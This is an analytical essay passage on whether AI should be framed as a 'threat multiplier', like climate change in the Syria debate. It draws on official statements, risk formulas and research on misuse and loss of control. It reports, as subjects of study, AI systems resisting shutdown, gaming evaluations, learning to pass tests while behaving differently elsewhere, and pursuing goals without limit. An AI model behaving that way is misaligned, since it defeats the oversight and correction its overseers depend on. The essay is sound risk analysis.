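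A defender of the multiplier claim could accept almost all of this. A dry year does more damage when fuel for irrigation pumps suddenly costs more than four times as much, which is the kind of interaction the claim predicts. But both shocks hit the same farmers at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

The evidence was thinnest for the last link, from migration to unrest. Selby and colleagues found that people who argued for this link had relied on journalism and advocacy, and had done no statistical tests or interviews of their own. The migrants were also a small part of the pressure on Syria's cities. In the years before the war, natural growth added about three million people, 1.5 million refugees arrived from Iraq, and about a million Syrians moved from the countryside to towns for all sorts of reasons.

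*Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (Hsiang and Burke, 2025) estimates how much human-caused drought raised the risk of conflict in Syria, using figures from around 2015. Rainfall was 2.48 standard deviations below normal, of which Kelley and colleagues had attributed 1.08 to human influence. Studies from around the world suggested that each standard deviation of persistent drought raises conflict risk by about 3.5%. Multiplying 1.08 by 3.5% gives an increase of nearly 4%, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 7.3%. If Syria's risk of civil war had been 10%, human-caused drought would have raised it to about 10.4%. Hsiang and Burke therefore reject the idea that climate change accounts for most of the risk.

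This estimate could be too high or too low. If Selby and colleagues are right about the drying trend, the human contribution to the drought could be close to zero. But Hsiang and Burke left out the unusual heat of those years because nobody had worked out how much of it humans had caused, and heat affects conflict more than drought does. They also assumed that Syria would respond like an average country, whereas under the multiplier claim, a badly governed country with failing farms would respond more. Their percentage method does give a larger absolute increase when the initial risk is high, but that pattern is an assumption built into the method.

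Xie and colleagues credit Selby and others with debunking the strongest versions of the Syrian story, but they cite more recent research suggesting that low rainfall was one cause of the conflict and that other causes probably mattered more.

### When the claim can be refuted

Part of the Syrian dispute was about what people were claiming. Selby and colleagues separate four versions of the claim: that climate was the war's final spark, its main cause, a significant contributor, or a contributor to some unknown degree. Politicians and scholars moved between these, and Kelley and colleagues used several in a single paper. Evidence can count against the first three, but the fourth is "essentially unfalsifiable" because no one can show that a drought had no effect on a war. Someone who begins with the first version can therefore retreat to the fourth under criticism without admitting an error.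 Selby and colleagues responded by asking whether there was good evidence for the claim, which puts the burden of proof on those who make it.

Precise claims about climate's role in a war can fail when checked against the evidence. Ban Ki-moon said in 2007 that the war in Darfur began as an ecological crisis, arising partly from climate change. Selby and colleagues cite a study of rainfall records that found the war neither took place during a drought nor came directly after one.

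The multiplier claim can be defended whatever happens after a drought. If war follows, its defenders can say that the drought multiplied an existing threat, and if peace follows, they can say that there was no threat to multiply. To prevent this, researchers have to decide which countries count as fragile before they look at what happened. They also have to state how large an effect would matter. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel chose a 10% change in conflict per standard deviation change in climate, a threshold they admit is arbitrary, and checked whether each study that found no clear effect could rule out one that large. Two well-known studies of African civil wars could not, so their null results did little to refute the claim.

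Climate researchers could run such tests because they had unusually good data. Weather stations record drought whether or not a war follows, and scholars have compiled lists of conflicts by date and place, which also show where and when there were none. Most importantly, rainfall varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to politics, so comparing wet and dry years is close to running an experiment. The effects of fragility are harder to isolate because it changes slowly and occurs alongside poverty, past wars and much else. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that drought was a cause, but they remain unsure which of a country's weaknesses made it dangerous.

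A refutable version of the claim might be that a dry growing season raises the yearly chance of communal violence by at least a tenth in farming districts without irrigation, and by less in irrigated ones.

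## How security documents describe AI as a multiplier

Officials who warn that AI worsens existing threats seldom specify how large the effect is or where it should show up. They usually write that AI "amplifies" or "exacerbates" dangers, or that it is a "force multiplier", and some add that AI is a danger in itself. They tend not to use the term "threat multiplier", which is more common in the writing of security vendors and the trade press.

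### The words officials use

A Cambodian minister used a phrase close to Goodman's "threat multiplier" when the UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025. He said AI could become either "a multiplier for insecurity and conflict" or a catalyst for peace, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. In 2014, CNA's retired officers had used "catalyst" for something worse than a multiplier.

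Other speakers used ordinary verbs instead of the multiplier metaphor. Denmark's representative said that AI "exacerbates the security threats we face", for example by amplifying disinformation or cyberattacks. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, said that AI in the wrong hands could amplify cyberattacks and lower the threshold for conflict.

The UK government had made a fuller version of the claim two years earlier, in its 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. It judged that by 2025 generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones", and expected it to act as "a force multiplier for safety and security risks". Because it described AI as strengthening risks rather than a force, it was making Goodman's claim about AI in slightly different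 words.

Journalists sometimes add the multiplier metaphor themselves. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. The next day, Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) paraphrased them as calling AI a force multiplier, a term their statement does not use.

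A few bodies have described AI both as an amplifier of existing threats and as a source of new ones. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, wrote in *Defending America in the AI Era* (2021) that AI applications are "transforming existing threats, creating new classes of threats" and emboldening adversaries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) also makes both claims. It lists cyberattacks, faked media and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the existing risks that AI makes worse.

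### Did the idea come from climate security?

Neither the British officials nor the Five Eyes agencies mentioned Goodman, CNA or the climate debate, and no speaker at the Security Council that day cited climate change as a precedent for describing AI this way.

Some speakers described AI and climate change in the same terms. Yemen's vice-president, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, said that AI carried risks that could "exacerbate instability", especially in countries with long-running conflicts, and soon afterwards used the same words about environmental challenges. This is weak evidence that one idea came from the other, because "exacerbate" is a common word. Still, by 2025 UN officials had been calling climate change a threat multiplier for sixteen years, and a diplomat could easily have absorbed the pattern without knowing where it came from. Russia's representative questioned whether AI in general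 belonged within the Council's mandate, as developing countries had done with climate change in 2007.

The description of AI as a multiplier more likely comes from the military term "force multiplier" than from climate security. Goodman adapted that term for climate change, and British officials applied it to AI directly. It also fits the meaning better, because most official writing about AI describes a criminal, a terrorist or a state getting a better tool, whereas a drought has no user. Unless someone finds an author who cites the climate precedent, or a drafter who remembers it, the two usages are similar only in form.

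### Five claimed mechanisms

Officials and researchers give five main reasons why AI would make an existing threat worse. Terrorism researcher Daniel Byman and computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian describe several of them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

- **Cost:** Extremist groups once needed printing presses, translators and media teams. Byman and Subrahmanian write that generative AI does much of that work for very little money.
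- **Speed:** The Five Eyes agencies warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack.
- **Scale:** British officials expected criminals to run scams and impersonations more often, and hackers to break into systems on a larger scale.
- **Skill:** The same officials thought AI would almost certainly let less sophisticated attackers attempt "previously unattainable attacks".
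- **Reach:** AI translation carries propaganda across languages, and a propagandist can tailor it to audiences with different grievances.

These mechanisms should produce different patterns of attack. If AI mainly cuts costs, the same people should attack more often using familiar methods, whereas if it mainly supplies skill, new attackers should appear. Skill also fits the idea of multiplication least well. If someone wanted to carry out an attack but could not have done so without AI, there was no baseline threat to multiply, and AI would have created one.

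Nearly all these writers acknowledge that defenders can use the same tools. The Five Eyes agencies urge organisations to use AI to find flaws earlier and respond faster. The claim that AI amplifies a threat therefore implies that attackers gain more from it than defenders do, and none of these documents measures whether that is true.

### Hackers and fraudsters

The British officials took existing crime and hacking as their baseline threat. They expected AI to make fraud, data theft and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) more frequent and more sophisticated. But they thought AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, and that criminals were less likely to succeed in using it to create new kinds of malicious software. Google's *AI and the future of national security*, also from the early years of generative AI, similarly said that attackers could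 use the technology to "accelerate and amplify attacks" but had not yet developed novel capabilities with it.

Outsiders can't easily check the British evidence, because the officials drew on research, intelligence assessments, expert opinion and public sources without saying which source supported which claim. Their charts show that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, that companies had overtaken universities in building notable AI systems, and that training these systems took more and more computing power. The charts track the growth of AI but don't compare attacks with and without it.

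They did attach probabilities to their words. On their scale, "almost certain" means 95 to 100%, "likely" 55 to 75% and "unlikely" 25 to 35%. So when they wrote that AI would almost certainly act as a force multiplier, they were at least 95% confident. But they didn't estimate how large the effect would be, so they would have been right whether fraud rose by 1% or doubled.

By June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies expected a larger effect, and sooner. They wrote that the most advanced models would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Their three-page statement contains no data, and according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, they did not specifically cite secret or classified sources for this conclusion either. The signatories see attacks that outsiders never hear about, and agencies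 often have good reason to withhold evidence, so their shared alarm deserves some weight, but it doesn't help in estimating the size of the effect.

The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups as the main cyber threats, but its section on those threats does not mention AI. The section reports that ransomware groups are moving to faster, higher-volume attacks, but gives no reason for the change.

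When Gabbard (2026) presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee, she said in her prepared statement that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" because it makes both attackers and defenders faster and more effective. Her one example was from August 2025, when hackers used an AI tool to extort money from government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries. She called the hackers only "cyber actors", while Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) attributes the operation to China. Who ran it matters because a state with its own trained hackers would gain a very different amount from the same tool than a criminal working alone.

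Gabbard did give a figure for one baseline threat, saying that North Korean hackers probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. A claim that AI amplified those thefts would also need an estimate of how much the hackers would have stolen without it, which she did not give.

### Terrorists

Byman and Subrahmanian argue more carefully than the cyber agencies. They start from terrorism that is already decentralised, with lone attackers who absorb propaganda online. They expect AI to strengthen these trends without creating new forms of terrorism, and call the likely result "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

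Their main argument is historical. Terrorist groups work in secret with little money, and a failed experiment can expose their members or waste scarce supplies, so they keep to methods that work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks over the past decade. They do adopt new technology once it is cheap and common, as Islamic State did with social media.

The documents also cite recent cases. After the March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall, the Islamic State's Khorasan branch produced news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda reportedly offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build an explosive device.

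These cases show that terrorists use AI, but not that AI makes them more dangerous. In the Delhi case, the uplift is whatever ChatGPT added to what the suspect could have learned from videos. Byman and Subrahmanian note that much of the information is already online, that most propaganda fails, and that untrained attackers often fail too, through stress or inexperience. They therefore predict only "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors".

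Byman and Subrahmanian's own brief reveals a weakness in the historical argument. Terrorist groups have avoided innovation partly because they have few scientists and engineers. If AI lets people with little training do experts' work, as the two researchers say it does, the groups' past caution becomes a poorer guide to what they will try. Byman and Subrahmanian call for regular reappraisals for reasons like this. They also single out biological attacks as improbable but potentially catastrophic, especially if the attackers are cults or nihilists who, unlike most terrorist groups, have no supporters to lose.

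British officials had reached a similar view in 2023. They thought AI could help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and planning, but that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly still hamper sophisticated attacks.

The American assessment of 2026 explains the same trend without AI. According to the assessment, al-Qaeda and Islamic State turned to recruiting Americans online probably because military operations had damaged their ability to train attackers, and because tighter borders and better information-sharing had made it harder to send them. The trend that AI is supposed to reinforce therefore has other strong causes, and finding out what AI added requires separating its effect from theirs, as with the drought and the fuel prices in Syria.

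### Nuclear-armed rivals

At the Security Council debate Khawaja Muhammad Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, applied the same reasoning to war between states. He made three claims:

- AI lowers the threshold for using force, by making wars more feasible politically and operationally.
- AI leaves leaders less time to decide, and so less time for diplomacy.
- AI blurs the boundaries between domains, so that cyberattacks, physical strikes and propaganda combine in unpredictable ways.

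His baseline threat was hostility between armed states, especially nuclear-armed ones. The claim about the threshold resembles the claims about criminals, since both concern an aggressor who gains from a better tool. The claim about time differs because haste endangers both sides and could start a war neither wanted. Blurred domains would add to that danger if a government could not tell what kind of attack it was facing.

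Asif's evidence was the recent fighting between India and Pakistan. He said that for the first time one nuclear-armed state had used two kinds of weapon against another: autonomous loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and fast cruise missiles able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads. As a party to the conflict, Pakistan had an interest in how others judged it. Even if his account is accurate, it shows that a state was willing to use such weapons, but not whether it would have held back without them. A fast missile also shortens the time for decisions whether or not AI chose its target.

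The American assessment partly supports him. It says armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisions. It also cites a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the Second World War. But it attributes the spread of conflict to rivalry between major powers, instability, governments' willingness to use force and growing military capabilities, and does not single out AI.

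Al-Zubaidi's claim about countries with long-running conflicts was closer to a true multiplier claim, because it implies that AI does more damage where there is already conflict, so it should do more in Yemen than in Denmark. As evidence, he said that the Houthis, the armed movement his government is fighting, had used AI to spread misinformation. This is a single example from one side of the war, and testing the claim would also require a peaceful country for comparison. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the Council that there was "a clear lack of empirical data" on AI's effects in conflicts and asked for a worldwide survey.

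### AI as a threat in itself

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, warned the same session of three risks, only one of which, malicious use, depends on existing attackers. Another was that AI could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few hands. The third was misalignment, which at its extreme would mean people losing control of advanced AI. He told the Council that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably follow instructions, and that more capable ones could operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, a press summary of the debate, quotes him naming both misuse and misalignment as threats to humanity.

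Loss of control does not require an existing threat for AI to multiply. Bengio's evidence for it was the speed of recent progress and the failures of existing systems, including chatbots that had contributed to endangering people in mental health crises. Those cases are good evidence that developers cannot fully control the systems they have built, but much weaker evidence that an AI system could escape human control altogether, because that depends on what later systems can do. Bengio did not claim to know how likely that was, and argued for planning for such outcomes "even if their probability is small".

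Gabbard gave both kinds of warning in one statement. She said that AI would accelerate cyber threats, and she also spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The written assessment is milder. It calls for humans to keep control of the machines and for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Neither text gives an example of a machine acting against its users. Much of the assessment's AI section is about the danger that China will overtake the United States in AI.

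Officials also speak of new threats that don't involve machines acting on their own. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* covered a 2024 report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. According to Claims Journal's *AI is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), Gladstone warned of new categories of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction, and blamed them partly on competition between leading AI companies. A new kind of weapon would be a new threat, but if a person has to fire it, the harm is still misuse. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that AI's demand for energy and water, together with competition for minerals, was creating "new drivers of tension". These tensions can arise even if no one uses AI to attack anyone and the AI works as its developers intended.

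### Why the wording suits security bodies

If AI only makes attacks faster and more numerous, agencies can respond by doing their existing work faster. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to limit access to their systems, install security updates sooner, replace old equipment and rehearse for breaches, and acknowledge that "These actions are not new". It is less obvious which department should deal with an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes. The British government handled that subject separately in 2023. Its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes a paper that drew on intelligence assessments and covered security risks, and a companion discussion paper that covered loss of control.

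With this wording, officials also avoid forecasting how autonomous machines will become. The British officials noted that experts disagreed about whether generative AI was a step towards artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They limited their forecast to 2025 because the technology was changing fast and its effects were hard to assess. The American assessment mainly covers the year ahead. Concentrating on existing attackers is reasonable over such short periods. But anyone who now quotes the British line about amplifying existing risks as a general truth about AI is relying on a prediction that ran only to 2025.

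As with climate change, each government can choose which threats it describes AI as multiplying. According to Defense One, American officials at the 2024 hearing on the annual assessment focused on AI's use in election interference and propaganda. In 2026, there was no meaningful mention of those uses in either the hearing or the assessment. Deepfakes had not become harder to make in the meantime, but the Trump administration had closed a State Department office that worked against disinformation.

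Calling something a multiplier does not determine whether it gets onto an official list of threats. Gabbard had defended leaving climate change out of the 2025 assessment by saying that the document covered direct threats. The 2026 edition is also limited to "the most direct, serious threats", yet it gives AI its own heading. Defense One reads the assessment as treating AI as a force that shapes other threats. The assessment also mentions extreme weather, under migration. It predicts that extreme weather will keep driving people from poor countries indirectly, by worsening food supplies and livelihoods, which is as clear a multiplier claim as any it makes about AI.

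Definitions can also keep autonomous machines off the list of threats. The British officials defined a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". They applied this loosely, writing that people could also pose a threat through "mishap" and including failures in critical systems that no attacker need cause. Under a strict reading, a misaligned AI system would be only a risk, like a flood or faulty equipment, unless it was considered to have intentions of its own.

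## Where the multiplier model fits AI and where it fails

### A sum with a missing term

A formula makes it easier to see what the "threat multiplier" framing assumes about AI. Suppose several threats could each cause a disaster in a given year. For each threat i, let pᵢ be the chance of disaster without AI, and mᵢ the number by which AI multiplies that chance. Let d be the chance of a disaster that an AI system starts itself. If all these chances are small, the total risk R is roughly:

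R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + d

The pure multiplier framing sets d to zero, because it treats AI only as something that makes existing threats worse.

An example with two threats and invented numbers shows what difference d makes. Without AI, hackers have a 2% chance each year of blacking out a large country for a week, and AI multiplies that by 1.5. Terrorists have a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic with an engineered virus, and AI multiplies that by 5. The third row of the table adds a 1% chance that an AI system causes a disaster with no attacker behind it. The fourth row keeps that 1% but halves both baselines.

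| | Blackout | Pandemic | Started by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 2.1% |
| AI only as a multiplier | 3% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| AI as a multiplier and a source | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 4.5% |
| The same, with both baselines halved | 1.5% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.75% |

(Adding the chances counts years with two disasters twice. If the three are independent, the exact total in the third row is 4.45%.)

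Halving the baselines, perhaps through better policing, halves the risk that depends on hackers and terrorists, from 3.5% to 1.75%. The 1% risk that starts with AI stays the same, so its share of the total rises from 22% to 36%. If every hacker and terrorist gave up, that 1% would remain, whereas under the pure multiplier framing the risk would be zero.

The example also shows that a large multiplier can add little risk. AI's multiplier is much larger for a pandemic than for a blackout, but AI adds only 0.4 percentage points to the risk of a pandemic and 1 point to the risk of a blackout. The order reverses again if the pandemic is much deadlier. If a blackout kills a thousand people and a pandemic kills a million, AI adds 10 expected deaths a year through blackouts and 4,000 through pandemics.

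### What goes into the multiplier

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build the multiplier from four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They estimate each part without AI, then ask experts how it would change if the attackers had an AI system that could do tasks of a given difficulty. The changes multiply, so several small ones can have a large combined effect. For example, if AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, doubles how often each one tries and makes each attempt 50% more likely to succeed, m is 1.2 × 2 × 1.5, or 3.6, even if the damage from each success stays the same.

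A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its models gave higher expected losses with AI for seven of the nine, with the largest increase for phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs. The researchers call the numbers illustrative. Most of the estimates came from language models prompted to play experts. Nine human experts also assessed one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms, and some of the increases they estimated were more than ten times as large. The multiplier is therefore very uncertain even for a familiar crime. The study also treated the AI systems of October 2025 as the state of the art, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

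Some parts of the multiplier have a ceiling because no probability can exceed 100%. An attack that already succeeds 40% of the time can become at most 2.5 times as likely to succeed. The same limit applies to each step within an attack. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI system that makes one step certain doubles this to about 6%, and can raise it further only by helping with another step.

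The experts in the cyberattack study disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit.

The formula also stops working when disasters are common. If a country expects one serious attack every two years, its chance of at least one in a given year is about 39%. If AI triples the number of attacks, multiplying that chance by three gives an impossible 118%, whereas the true figure is about 78%. Fraud already happens every day, so AI can't make it more likely, only more frequent or more costly.

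A multiplier can also be below one. Two of the nine cyberattack models, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, gave lower losses with AI than without it. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. Murray and colleagues also attributed part of the drop to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates had. Neither explanation involves better defence, so the result is weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

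Better defence could still push m below one. If AI triples the number of attempted break-ins but also helps defenders repair enough flaws to cut the success rate by 80%, m is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the threat shrinks. The balance between attack and defence can vary by target. A bank with a large security team may become safer while a small hospital becomes easier to attack.

### The argument for amplification

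AI doesn't need to be very capable to make a large threat worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that even the AI of their time could raise the chance of an existential catastrophe, which they define, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They describe several routes:

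- States that race each other to develop AI may grow more hostile, which makes a nuclear first strike more likely.
- Social media algorithms that spread false claims make it harder for the public to respond to a pandemic or to climate change.
- AI tools could help people design dangerous pathogens.
- Training AI models uses energy and so adds to carbon emissions.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI multiplies some threats more than others. They expect it to have almost no effect on the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, except by weakening society's general ability to respond. Tension between states matters most in their account because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider.

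The paper doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are. Its ranking comes partly from counting the arrows in a causal diagram, and it calls such deductions "speculative at best". One arrow may matter more than five others combined. The paper gives good reasons to think some of the multipliers are above one, but using the formula requires knowing how large they are.

One of their routes also doesn't fully fit the multiplier model. They warn that AI surveillance could make a permanent repressive regime possible. Dictatorships already exist, so AI could be said to multiply that threat. But if AI let a regime last forever, when all earlier ones could eventually fall, it would have created a danger whose baseline was close to zero.

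Bales (2025) develops the argument further in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He asks whether AI could lead to catastrophe even if nobody builds an AI agent with insatiable goals and no single power dominates the world. In his threat model, AI causes many harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, which interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The combined damage then causes an existential catastrophe or amounts to one.

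The second step depends mainly on society's ability to cope. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken governments, while disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Rich people may shield themselves from the damage and so have less reason to use their power to fix it. Repeated emergencies can also exhaust institutions, as Covid did by leaving British hospitals with little spare capacity.

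The formula misses this kind of interaction because it only adds. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would cause 100 deaths by itself and an epidemic would cause 1,000. If both happen at once, the hospitals can't treat the sick, and 3,000 people die. The interaction causes the extra 1,900 deaths, so separate estimates of the two threats would leave them out.

Harms can also feed back into each other. Bales gives the example of disinformation that disrupts society and raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more receptive to disinformation. The total harm depends on how quickly the effect shrinks with each round. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm. If each round adds 90% as much, the total is ten times the original. If the rounds don't shrink at all, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

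Bales aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely. He deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as by strengthening cyber defence more than attack. He also notes that interactions can reduce harm, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. He therefore shows how modest harms could add up to a very large one, but can't show whether AI's overall effect is harmful.

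### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe by how they unfold. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

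Kasirzadeh illustrates the gradual route with an imagined world in 2035. AI-made propaganda has become almost impossible to tell from fact, criminals break into household devices, mass surveillance has eroded trust and automated trading has made markets unstable. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then tips the weakened world into crisis. The scenario shows how the hypothesis could work, but it isn't evidence that this will happen. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need models of these feedback loops, tested against history, and ways to recognise when a society is close to such a crisis.

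If there is such an edge, small multipliers can matter a lot. Suppose a society can absorb 10 units of strain and faces five problems of 1.5 units each, for a total of 7.5. If AI makes each problem 40% worse, the total rises to 10.5 and the society collapses. An analyst who studied the problems one at a time would have found five modest multipliers and little cause for alarm.

AI can act as a multiplier or as a source of harm in both gradual and sudden catastrophes, because how fast a catastrophe unfolds does not determine whether AI starts it.

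| | A person sets out to do harm | Nobody sets out to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Terrorists use AI to design and release a virus that ends civilisation | An AI system seizes the resources it needs to reach its goal |
| Gradual | Years of AI-assisted fraud, hacking and propaganda weaken a society until one more attack brings it down | Institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back |

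The last combination is one of Bales's three routes to catastrophe. Companies and governments that keep decisions in human hands lose out to those that delegate to AI systems, so control gradually passes to those systems. They may then pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of things people care about more. No enemy is involved, and each system may be doing what its owner asked. So even an argument that starts from familiar, interacting harms has to include something like d.

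### When the baseline is zero

If a kind of harm couldn't happen without AI, its baseline is zero, and no multiplier can describe how AI brings it about. Murray and colleagues run into this problem because they normally measure the risk that AI adds to a baseline, but want their general method to cover loss of control over AI as well as misuse. They acknowledge that the method works "somewhat differently" for loss of control, where there is no baseline. An analyst would have to estimate directly how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, which amounts to estimating d.

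The baseline can also be zero in cases of misuse. *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, treats a threat as intent multiplied by capability, so someone who wants to release a virus but can't make one scores zero until AI supplies the skill. The formula can handle this if it groups people together. If a few people in the world could already make the virus, the group's baseline is above zero, and AI multiplies it by increasing their number. If nobody could make it before, the new threat has to be added as a separate term. That term still isn't part of d, because a person starts the attack and the threat would vanish if nobody wanted to carry it out.

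An analyst could avoid the zero by describing the old threat more broadly, for example as machine failure in general, but p and m would then not be useful. The past frequency of industrial accidents can't show how often an AI agent will copy itself to another company's servers to avoid a shutdown. To get the right answer, m would have to account for everything new about the danger, and the analyst could only work out m by first estimating the new danger directly.

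The zero-baseline objection shows that the pure framing is incomplete if AI can start harm by itself. To show that AI can, supporters of the objection need a separate argument about how AI systems behave.

### Harm without an enemy

The best-known argument of this kind rests on two claims, which Kasirzadeh traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including one nobody would want. The second is that many different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. A system can't finish its task if it is switched off, and most tasks are easier with more money, computers or energy, so a system may try to protect itself and gather resources whatever its final goal is.

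Bostrom's example is an AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. It bears them no malice, and nobody told it to attack. In the formula's terms, the catastrophe would still happen even if every human threat had a baseline of zero.

The example shows that this kind of harm doesn't need an enemy, but it doesn't show that such harm is likely. The likelihood depends largely on whether developers would create a system that pursues one goal without limit, and whether that system could overcome everyone who tried to stop it. Bales notes that people may avoid building such systems, and that they could use other AI systems to resist one that tried to take power.

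The Federation of American Scientists describes a more ordinary way the danger could arise. Developers train AI systems to score well on measurable things, such as user approval, and a system may learn to win approval instead of being accurate. If it can also detect tests, it may learn to pass them while behaving the same as before elsewhere. Companies then give the system passwords, tools and access to sensitive systems, because it isn't much use without them. It then resembles a disloyal employee more than a faulty program. The Federation therefore writes that AI may make existing attackers more dangerous while also "potentially becoming a threat actor itself".

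This possibility complicates a formula that security analysts commonly use, in which risk is threat (T) times vulnerability (V) times consequence (C). Under that formula, a country with no enemies has no risk, however weak its defences. But the Federation describes weaknesses in training, oversight and access that can produce a threat where there was none. One way to include this is to replace T with H + f(V), where H is the threat from people and f(V) is the threat from AI systems that poor safeguards have allowed to go wrong. Even when H is zero, the risk is f(V) × V × C, which is above zero whenever such a threat exists and can do harm. Weak safeguards therefore raise the risk in two ways, by helping to create the threat and by leaving people exposed to it.

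The Federation calls the original formula a heuristic, not a literal equation. It is also cautious about the evidence for AI as a threat actor. Some models have resisted shutdown or manipulated the conditions of their evaluation in controlled tests, but critics say many of these tests were artificial or practically invited such behaviour. The Federation writes that AI today works mainly as a "capability multiplier" for existing actors. It holds that amplification describes most of the present danger but may not describe future danger.

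### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a rival view in a 2025 essay. They argued that AI is a powerful but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the steam engine. In the Federation's summary of this view, people remain the actors, and what matters is how companies, armies and governments adopt AI. On this view, the main dangers are that institutions deploy unreliable systems, staff trust the output too readily and more people gain dangerous abilities.

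The "normal technology" view resembles the pure multiplier framing, but it doesn't require d to be zero. The Federation notes that people who hold this view can still worry about accidents in safety-critical systems, and even about systems of limited autonomy that evade oversight. They doubt that d is large or that ordinary methods can't control it.

Research on accidents supports parts of both positions. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that when a system is complex and its parts affect each other quickly, small failures will sometimes combine into a serious accident, even if nobody is malicious or negligent. If so, d is above zero for many technologies, and AI may raise it by connecting systems that used to be separate. Other researchers, studying aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control, found that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents because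 they look for early signs of trouble and learn from near misses. On their account, d depends heavily on who is in charge. The Federation doubts that these habits will carry over easily to AI, since many competing organisations use it and often can't see how a system reached its decision.

The two sides also disagree about what would count as evidence. Past experience is a good guide to a normal technology but not to a rare catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe started by AI would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 26%. Even this assumes that AI systems stayed the same throughout, and a clean record with weak systems is little evidence that much stronger ones are safe. So there is very little evidence for setting d to zero because nothing terrible has happened yet, or for giving it any precise value.

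The evidence is better for baselines in cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues gave an expert twelve probabilities to check, having secretly changed three of them and the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This was a small test with one person, but it suggests that experts know enough about ordinary cyberattacks to notice a bad estimate. Experts have no comparable experience to check an estimate of d against.

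### When rivalry multiplies the danger from AI

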